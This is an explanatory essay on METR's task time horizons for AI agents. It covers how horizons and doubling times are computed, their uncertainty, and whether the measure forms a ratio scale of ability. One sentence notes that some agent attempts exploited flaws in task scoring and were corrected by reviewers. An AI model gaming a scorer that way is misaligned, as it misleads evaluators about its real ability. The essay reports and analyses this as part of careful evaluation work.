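# Task time horizons for AI agents: are they a ratio scale, and how robust are their doubling times?

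## What is a task time horizon, and what would make it a ratio scale?

A task time horizon measures what an AI agent can do by how long the same work takes humans. An AI agent here means a language model with software tools that let it write code, run it, read the result and carry on over many steps. If an agent attempts many different tasks that each take a skilled programmer two hours, such as finding and repairing a fault in an unfamiliar program, and completes about half of them, its time horizon is two hours. A later agent that completes half of the four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. Calling that agent twice as capable, as people readily do, is harder to justify than it looks.

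METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the human time at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at a chosen level, called the success threshold, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. Human time is how long skilled people took when they completed the task, or an expert's estimate where no reliable timing exists. To measure it, METR pays and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners. They have about five years of experience on average and start each task with no prior context. A two-hour task is therefore roughly what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and someone who already works on the project might need much less time.

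The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests advanced AI systems. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists among METR's aims assessing the industry-wide risk that people lose control of such systems, and finding better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to that loss of control. The usual score, the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, is poorly suited to this purpose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon measure, argues that benchmark makers often choose questions because current models fail them, and that models reach the top of each new benchmark ever faster. This makes it hard to track progress over many years. A test that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could partly pass is trivial for a model from 2025, and GPT-2 would score zero on a test that is hard for the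 newer model.

A percentage score also depends on how difficulty is spread over the questions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 announcement, mentions tests in which some questions are impossible. If a fifth of them are, a score that stops at 80% has reached the test's ceiling, but it looks like a plateau in AI progress.

METR compares weak and strong models on a single scale, the time tasks take people. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as identifying the shell script among four files. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours. On this scale, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had one of 110 minutes. METR originally reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since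 2019. It updated the graph in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence from METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

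### Two common misreadings

According to Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people read too much into the graph of these horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, but it is often mistaken for how long the agent works alone. METR explains that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

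The hours also don't simply add up across separate tasks. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In a note that METR published nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors accordingly describes the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

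An agent also can't be relied on to complete every task shorter than its horizon. The horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time on average, and its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success rates rise only slowly as tasks get shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at an 80% threshold was four to six times shorter than at 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes. According to the lead author's note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where errors are costly and hard to spot. The horizon also applies to METR's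 kind of task, which is mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic checks.

According to the same note, twice the horizon does not mean twice the automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more labour to fix. So "twice" could refer to the horizon in hours or to practical value to an employer. It could also refer to ability, but defining "twice the ability" requires a theory of measurement.

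### Stevens's scale types

The standard vocabulary for measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He was responding to a committee of British scientists who had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and proposed asking what kind of measurement a given set of rules produces.

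The kinds of scale differ in how freely we can choose the numbers. A carpenter can record a table's length in inches or centimetres. Both records are equally legitimate, so a meaningful statement about the length must be true in both or false in both. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) notes that statisticians now call a change from one legitimate record to another an admissible or permissible transformation.

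On a **nominal scale**, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. A club can reassign them in any way that gives different players different numbers. The only information this preserves is whether two numbers refer to the same player or to different ones.

The hardness of minerals is Stevens's example of an **ordinal scale**. Any transformation that preserves order is permissible, so hardnesses of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 50 and 51. The third mineral is harder than the second in both versions, but the gaps are equal only in the first, so equal gaps have no meaning on this scale.

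Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is measured on an **interval scale**. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by a formula of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two steps are equal to each other on both scales. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so whether one day is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale's arbitrary zero.

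A **ratio scale** has a non-arbitrary zero, and the only permissible change is to the unit, x′ = ax. For example, a plank that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in inches. Stevens's standard examples are length and weight. He classifies calendar dates as an interval scale, since different calendars start from different years, but periods of time as a ratio scale, since "one period may be correctly defined as double another".

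Later measurement theory recognises a type missing from the 1946 list, the **log-interval scale**, on which the numbers can be multiplied by a positive constant and raised to a positive power, x′ = ax^b. For example, the short side of a sheet of paper is 210 millimetres for A4, 297 for A3 and 420 for A2. Each step up multiplies the side by about 1.41 and the area by 2. By either measure, the ratio of A2 to A3 equals the ratio of A3 to A4. A3 is "twice as big" as A4 only by area, but if "size" means no more than whatever both measures grade, neither measure is wrong. A log-interval scale therefore preserves whether ratios are equal, but not how large they are. The name comes from taking logarithms, which gives log x′ = b·log x + log a, the rule for an interval scale.

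Conversely, *What is a Ratio Scale?*, a short note from the field of educational testing, points out that anyone can turn an interval scale into a scale of ratios by choosing an origin and exponentiating. It concludes that the distinctions between these scale types have no mathematical importance. That is fair as algebra, but the choice of unit on the interval scale becomes a choice of power after exponentiation, and that power determines whether a given improvement counts as a doubling or a quadrupling. Positive numbers with tidy ratios are therefore not evidence that the ratios describe anything.

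### Minutes of work and ability in minutes

Minutes form a ratio scale. A task that takes a programmer 120 minutes takes twice as long as one that takes 60, and this is still true if the times are given in seconds or hours. A time horizon uses those minutes to measure an agent's ability, so it is a ratio scale of ability only if ability has a ratio structure that the minutes reproduce.

Stevens had faced the same gap with loudness. Everyone agreed that the physical strength of a sound could be measured, but the committee disagreed about whether the sensation could be. Stevens defended the sone scale as a ratio scale of loudness because listeners had separately judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. He denied that sensations must be addable, as weights are, but he did require a procedure for establishing when two ratios are equal. For AI agents, the corresponding procedure would have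 to show that going from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon is the same improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. Task times cannot show this, because they measure how long people take.

How much of the usual talk about AI progress makes sense depends on the answer:

| If minutes measure ability on this scale | one may rewrite them as | and these claims stay meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | agent B is more capable than agent A |
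| Interval | ax + b | C is as far ahead of B as B is of A |
| Log-interval | ax^b | ability grows exponentially; its doubling time has halved |
| Ratio | ax | B is twice as capable as A; ability doubles every seven months |

An example shows how the last two rows differ. Suppose that squared minutes measured ability just as well as minutes do. If the horizon doubled every seven months, ability would then double every three and a half. If the horizon later doubled every three and a half months, ability would double every 1.75. With either measure, growth would be exponential and the later pace would be twice the earlier one, but the seven-month doubling time would describe human working time, not ability. Much of the public interest in horizons is about acceleration, and the weaker scale is enough to measure that.

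Even the weaker claim that time horizons form a log-interval scale needs empirical support. Narens (1981) observes that assuming a scale type implicitly makes empirical assumptions about the thing measured. According to *Basic Measurement Theory*, whether a scale is an interval scale has a definite answer, even if it is hard to prove, and does not depend on the experimenter's whims. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. On that estimate, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If equal multiples of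 human time are unequal steps in ability, then minutes are not a log-interval scale of ability either, at least over that range.

The graph would still have some value despite a failure of this kind. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise the use of Stevens's categories to guide the design of statistical software. Stevens himself accepted that researchers often get useful results from averages that their scales do not strictly permit, but he advised care with the conclusions. The scale types are most useful here for separating claims that need a ratio scale of capability from claims that don't. With task length measured in human hours, a forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks can be sound even if "twice as capable" means nothing.

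Forecasts in human hours need a doubling time that does not depend on METR's choices, and permissible transformations help identify which choices could change it. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the forecast dates but leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR estimated in its announcement that a tenfold error would move the arrival of a given capability by about two years. This is right, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. An error that stretches long horizons proportionally more than short ones acts like raising every horizon to a power, which changes the doubling time.

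Three of METR's choices could either scale all horizons by the same factor or change how fast they grow. The first is the success threshold, because horizons at 80% success might grow faster or slower than horizons at 50%. The second is the mix of tasks, since agents may be improving at different speeds on different kinds of work. The third is the human baselines. Using a different group of people, or combining their attempts into a single time differently, could raise every task's estimated time by the same proportion or raise the times of long tasks most.

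## How are a horizon and its doubling time calculated?

For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the agent's success on tasks to the time humans take to complete them. The task mix and the human baselines supply the data for this curve, and METR reads the agent's horizon off it at a chosen success threshold. METR then plots the logarithms of many agents' horizons against the agents' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

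### Tasks, timings and attempts

METR's original suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. SWAA ("software atomic actions") supplied the other 66, which are single steps in a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

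METR wrote the SWAA tasks because its first estimate of the doubling time changed too much with the choice of models. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, the horizons of nine models from 2023 and 2024 doubled about every six months. With only the 2024 models, the doubling time was about three months. A longer trend had to include GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed every task that takes people more than a minute, so METR needed shorter tasks. Its staff wrote them all before seeing any AI attempts, to avoid favouring particular models.

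To time the tasks, the study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and in 236 of 249 on SWAA. A task's human time is normally the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts, but METR's researchers estimated it for 21 HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to achieve the best score they could, so all its tasks count as eight hours long. An agent succeeds on one of these tasks if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

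The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the ordinary average is 75 minutes but the geometric mean is 60, twice the faster time and half the slower one. Kwa and colleagues chose it because people's times on the same task tend to differ by factors rather than by a fixed number of minutes, and because it predicted AI success better than the ordinary average.

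In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the baseliners. METR now runs six attempts per task. Software and human reviewers check for attempts that exploited a flaw in the scoring, and the reviewers correct those results.

METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, it sets a pass mark at human level. These pass marks greatly affect some horizons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes with pass marks and nearly two hours with partial credit. METR thinks the longer figure is too high, because an agent can average half marks on a task more easily than it can match human performance half the time.

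### The success curve

Each task now has a human time, t, and a share of attempts in which the agent succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope of its curve. σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50% whatever the slope.

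The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^β

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 4^0.8, or about 3 to 1, a success rate of about 75%. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the odds are about 1 to 3 and the success rate is about 25%. The curve depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope would have a 75% success rate on three-hour tasks.

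To find the horizon at any other success threshold p, one sets P equal to p and solves for t:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 1/β is 1.25 in this example. 0.25^1.25 is about 0.177, which multiplied by 120 minutes gives about 21 minutes. At 99%, the same formula gives 23 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, and reliable human times for such tasks are hard to get.

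The slope of an agent's curve determines how far apart its 50% and 80% horizons are, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can have quite different 80% horizons. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 2 it is half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its slope was close to 1.

METR adapted this formula from item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing. Those models normally estimate the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from right and wrong answers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time, and estimates only h and β for each agent. Horizons are therefore in minutes rather than on an abstract ability scale, and testing a new agent does not change the horizons of earlier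 ones. But METR has to assume that a task's difficulty for AI agents rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption in their re-analysis of 228 tasks.

### Fitting the curve to the results

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. In a technical note on the method, METR gives the quantity to maximise, which is a sum over all tasks:

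sum of w·(S·ln P + (1 − S)·ln(1 − P))

S is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeded at a task, P is the curve's prediction for that task, and w is the task's weight.

The weights stop large groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. HCAST, for example, has a family of crossword tasks that differ mainly in grid size. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. In a family of 16, each task counts a quarter as much as a one-off task, and the whole family counts as much as four one-off tasks. This is a compromise between treating all tasks equally and treating all families equally. Dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%, according to METR.

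Failures on very easy tasks can affect the fit much more. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the agent manages only 90%, the sum falls sharply. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks but may also cross 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. When METR changed the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

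This happens because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so a very strong agent has few results at lengths well beyond its horizon to constrain the curve. The 50% point then depends partly on how the agent did on tasks hundreds of times shorter. METR has also tried curves of other shapes, some of which give less weight to these failures.

A mistake in METR's own fitting had a similar effect. Until March 2026, its program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak agents and lengthen those of strong ones, so growth looked somewhat faster than it was. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

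### From horizons to a doubling time

Each agent now has a horizon and a release date, which METR takes as the day its developer first announced the model publicly. METR uses only frontier models, those among the most capable when they came out, so the trend describes the leading edge of AI and not the average system. It fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, the method that minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

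ln h = a + b × (release date)

Doubling a horizon adds ln 2, about 0.693, to its natural logarithm, so the doubling time is 0.693/b. If b is 1.19 per year, the horizon doubles every 0.58 years, or about 212 days.

In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249, using 11 frontier models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. The current version of METR's paper adds o3 and gives 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

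METR also tried fitting linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, and hyperbolic growth, in which it accelerates until it becomes infinite on a particular date. Both fitted the horizons poorly. The exponential trend had an R² of at least 0.96, meaning release date accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons.

This is strong evidence against linear growth, but much weaker evidence that the pace was constant. Horizons rose from two seconds to 59 minutes, which is almost 11 doublings. With a rise that large, a straight line on a log scale would still have a high R² even if the trend sped up noticeably.

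METR considered two more flexible curves, one whose growth rate increases and one that eventually levels off, but decided that both would probably overfit so few points. Slightly accelerating growth and the early part of a curve that later flattens are both almost indistinguishable from ordinary exponential growth.

### Why two end points are not a trend

Comparing an early horizon with a recent one gives a rough doubling time without a regression. The longest horizon of any public model was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, 20 months later, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Growing from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 27), and 20 months divided by 4.75 is one doubling every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues' estimate is shorter, at about 3.6 months.

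One problem with the shortcut is that the two horizons come from different suites. The one-hour figure comes from TH1.0 and the 27-hour figure from TH2, which has new and harder tasks. Changing the suite can change the same agent's horizon. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

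GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. Using both models' horizons from the older task suite, TH1.0, gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, and using both from the newer suite, TH1.1, gives 4.9 months. Taking GPT-4's horizon from TH1.0 and GPT-5's from TH1.1 gives 5.5 months, but that figure combines the improvement between the models with the effect of changing the tasks.

The shortcut also relies on just two measurements, so an error in either directly changes the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the one-hour figure, had a 95% interval of 28 to 94 minutes on TH1.0. Growth to 27 hours implies a doubling time of 3.4 months if the starting horizon was 28 minutes, and 4.9 months if it was 94. A line fitted to many agents on one suite is less sensitive to any single horizon, and it also uses the models released in between. The 4.2-month figure is therefore a rough check on the size of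 the published 3.6 months, and the difference between them doesn't indicate that either is wrong.

### What the error bars cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result could vary by repeatedly resampling the data. Each round first draws task families from the suite at random with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. METR then recalculates the weights and fits the curves again. The original study ran 10,000 rounds, and the 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

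The program draws whole families first because agents tend to do similarly well on similar tasks. Sixteen versions of a crossword puzzle contain less information about an agent than 16 unrelated tasks, and treating them as unrelated would make the intervals too narrow.

The intervals for individual horizons are still wide, especially for strong agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and the best models can already complete most of its tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

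The doubling time has a much narrower interval, about 19% either way in the original study, because the agents all attempt the same tasks. If a suite contains many tasks that are easy for AI, every agent's horizon will be too long, which raises the whole trend line but barely changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon. But if only the long tasks were unusually easy for AI, the estimated doubling time would be too short.

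METR describes its intervals as showing how much the estimate could change with an entirely new set of tasks. The intervals apply only if the new tasks are of the same general kind, so they don't cover a deliberate change in the mix of tasks. They are also a lenient test of whether two of METR's suites agree, because TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 tasks in TH1.0, some in revised form. The two suites should therefore give much closer results than two independent ones would.

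The bootstrap also leaves out errors in human time. Each task keeps the same human time in every round, whether it comes from several successful attempts or from a researcher's estimate. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty, the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

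Kwa and colleagues separately tested how several other sources of error would change the date on which the trend reaches a one-month horizon. They resampled the models, varied the weights and the slope penalty, and multiplied each human time by a random factor. In the March 2025 version, the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts accounted for most of the uncertainty. The random factors make some human times too long and others too short, so much of their effect on the trend averages out, which would not happen with a systematic error in the times of the longest tasks.

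## Does human time give the measure a true zero and meaningful ratios?

Minutes of human work have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but the difficulty of a task and the ability of an agent may have neither. Descriptions of the time horizon often merge the three. In its FAQ, METR calls the horizon a measure of a task's difficulty, and Cotra writes that METR measures difficulty by the time a human expert would need. Time is a sensible way to grade tasks, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as difficult, and an agent that can handle it isn't necessarily twice as able.

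### Minutes, difficulty and ability

Elapsed minutes form a ratio scale, and they also add up: two hours of work followed by three more take five hours.

Researchers have to infer how difficult a task is for AI agents from how often agents succeed at it. In item response theory, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, multiplied by a slope. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps unchanged, and tripling them all leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged if the slope is divided by three. Researchers therefore can't use test results to choose between these scales.

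Nguyen and Fithian, who estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks in this way, therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They set expected difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time at the shortest and longest tasks in the suite, but their model would have fitted equally well with other values. Ratios of difficulty depend on the chosen zero, so difficulty is an interval scale at best. For example, subtracting 3 from everything turns difficulties of 8 and 4 into 5 and 1, which changes their ratio from 2 to 5.

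An agent's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, so ability has the same limits as difficulty. METR uses the logarithm of human time as difficulty, so the gap between a two-hour and a four-hour horizon is a difference in ability rather than a ratio, and its size is one doubling of human time. Each doubling is the same step in ability only if actual difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time.

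### How rescaling changes a doubling time

Suppose the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months. After m months it is

h = h₀·2^(m/d)

Multiplying every horizon by a constant c gives c·h₀·2^(m/d), which still doubles every d months. The constant could come from switching from minutes to hours, or from using a group of programmers who take three times as long on every task. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time.

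Raising every horizon to a power k gives h₀^k·2^(km/d), which doubles every d/k months. Squaring the minutes (k = 2) halved the doubling time in the earlier example. Taking square roots (k = ½) would turn the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported into 7.2. Neither figure is a doubling time for ability until someone chooses a value for k.

Other increasing functions can change the shape of the growth. The table shows five ways to express the progress of a series of agents whose horizon doubles every seven months.

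| Month | Horizon in hours | Three times the horizon | Square root of the horizon | Doublings since month 0 | Success on eight-hour tasks (slope 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19% |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 | 1 | 27% |
| 14 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| 21 | 8 | 24 | 2.8 | 3 | 50% |
| 28 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

All five rank the agents in the same order. The first three grow exponentially, the count of doublings grows linearly, and the success rate rises by about 9 to 12 percentage points at a time before levelling off near 100%.

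A different measure can also make growth look faster than exponential. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon that compares agents with the success rates of METR's human baseliners instead of a fixed 50%. On that measure, a super-exponential curve fits better. The new horizon also depends on human success rates, so it does more than rescale METR's, but both describe the progress of the same models.

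"The horizon doubled" therefore means that, on METR's kind of task, the human time at which the fitted success rate crosses 50% is twice what it was. To say that ability doubled, we would also need a way to fix the power k. A balance does this for weight. Two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram weight, but in squared kilograms the values would be 1, 1 and 4, which don't add up. For AI agents, we would want a zero that marks the absence of ability, and a way of combining tasks so that their demands on an agent add up as their minutes do.

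### Where is zero?

METR's trend line never reaches zero, because it is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Extending the line back from GPT-2's two seconds gives one second, then half a second, and so on without end. An agent that failed every task wouldn't have a measured horizon of zero either. A shorter horizon would always fit its results better, so METR could say only that the true horizon was too short for the suite to detect.

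Measurements of the shortest horizons are also rough. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa writes that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But these figures differ sixfold, so the ratio of a later agent's horizon to GPT-2's could be wrong by a similar factor.

Guessing is another complication because, without a correction for it, an agent with no ability would have a positive horizon. One of METR's shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four files, and an agent that chose at random would be right a quarter of the time. If the slope is 1, a 25% success rate corresponds to a horizon one third as long as the task.

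Human time also includes work that may have little to do with what makes a task hard, such as reading the instructions. Suppose two tasks require one minute and ten minutes of real work, plus two minutes of overhead each. People then take 3 minutes and 12 minutes, so the ratio between the tasks falls from 10 to 4. With the same overhead, the ratio for tasks with one hour and ten hours of real work falls only to about 9.7.

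Overhead of this kind could even create a false acceleration. Suppose an agent's horizon in real work grows from one minute to 64 in six doublings of seven months each. With two minutes of overhead included, the measured horizon grows from three minutes to 66, which is about 4.5 doublings, or one every 9.4 months. Over the next six doublings at the same real pace, the measured doubling time is 7.05 months, so progress would seem to have sped up by a third.

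The two-minute figure is invented, and it can't apply to METR's shortest tasks, which take people a few seconds. But METR's baseliners do need time to get oriented, because they start without context. If that time is proportional to the task's length, it only changes the unit. If it is about the same on every task, it shrinks the ratios between short tasks and barely changes those between long ones.

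### Do tasks add up?

Consecutive hours add up, but METR doesn't add up tasks in the same way. Under its rule, a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, and it treats a search for a few passages in ten million words similarly. This suits a measure of sustained work, but it gives up addition, which makes ratios of weights and lengths meaningful. If two one-hour tasks don't make a two-hour task, we can't infer from the minutes alone that a two-hour task demands twice as much as a one-hour task.

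Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a model in which something does add up. It borrows the idea of a constant hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Each minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same small risk that the agent will fail. Success then declines with length as a radioactive substance decays, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life:

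P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the horizon. The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

A task of length t contains t/h half-lives, and each one halves the agent's chance of success, whether it comes early or late. If risk is measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of that chance, it equals t/h. It is then zero for a task of zero length, and the risks of two tasks in sequence add. An agent with twice the horizon faces half the risk per minute. If the model were right, the horizon would be a ratio scale of reliability, and k would have to be 1.

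If the hazard rate is constant throughout a task, halving it doubles the horizon at every success threshold. This would also explain why horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at almost the same rate, which *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the theory behind METR's trend, presents as a puzzle.

### How well does a constant hazard fit?

METR's two published thresholds, 50% and 80%, allow a test of the model. An agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing three such stretches. Its 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, or more exactly ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322. Its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

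For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18.

Both ratios date from before METR removed the penalty that made its curves too flat, so they are probably too low. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's public data. On TH1.0, GPT-5 had a slope of 1.11, which implies a ratio of 0.29, not far from Ord's prediction. But on the larger TH1.1 suite, 19 of 20 models had slopes of 1 or less, which means their 80% horizons were no more than a quarter of their 50% horizons.

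These ratios also depend on the curve METR fits. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100% and their 50% horizons fell by up to 35%. Changes of that size would bring many of the ratios closer to 0.32, so the ratios are weak evidence against a constant hazard.

Human results fit the model much worse. Ord notes that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, because it halves the rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) This may be because people recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. The results also combine people of different skill, which would make the success rate fall more slowly on long tasks even if each person had a constant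 hazard.

### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk per minute to change during a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the shape κ is 1, this is Ord's original model. The risk falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The fitted κ was mostly around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. He didn't count the better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

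The Weibull curve is hard to distinguish from METR's own, as a comparison at different task lengths shows.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull (κ = 0.6) | METR's curve (slope 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the horizon | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| 1/4 of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 73% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 13% |

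The last two columns differ clearly only on tasks much longer than the horizon, and METR has few such tasks for strong agents. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the Weibull did about as well as METR's own curve. The two curves can still give very different horizons at very high success rates. In the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's, and Ord concludes that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain.

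Under a Weibull curve, the power k is no longer 1. With κ at 0.6, doubling the horizon reduces the accumulated risk on any given task by about a third, whereas under a constant hazard it would halve the risk. Under the Weibull curve, h^0.6 doubles when the risk halves. If the horizon doubles every seven months, h^0.6 doubles every 11.7 months.

But a fitted κ below 1 doesn't show that risk falls within any single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest, with a constant hazard on each. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 45%. If the overall hazard were constant, its success rate on two-hour tasks would be the square of this, 20%, but it is 36%. The agent fails almost all the harder two-hour tasks, so nearly all its successes come from the easier ones. Ord's 2025 essay raised this possibility in a footnote.

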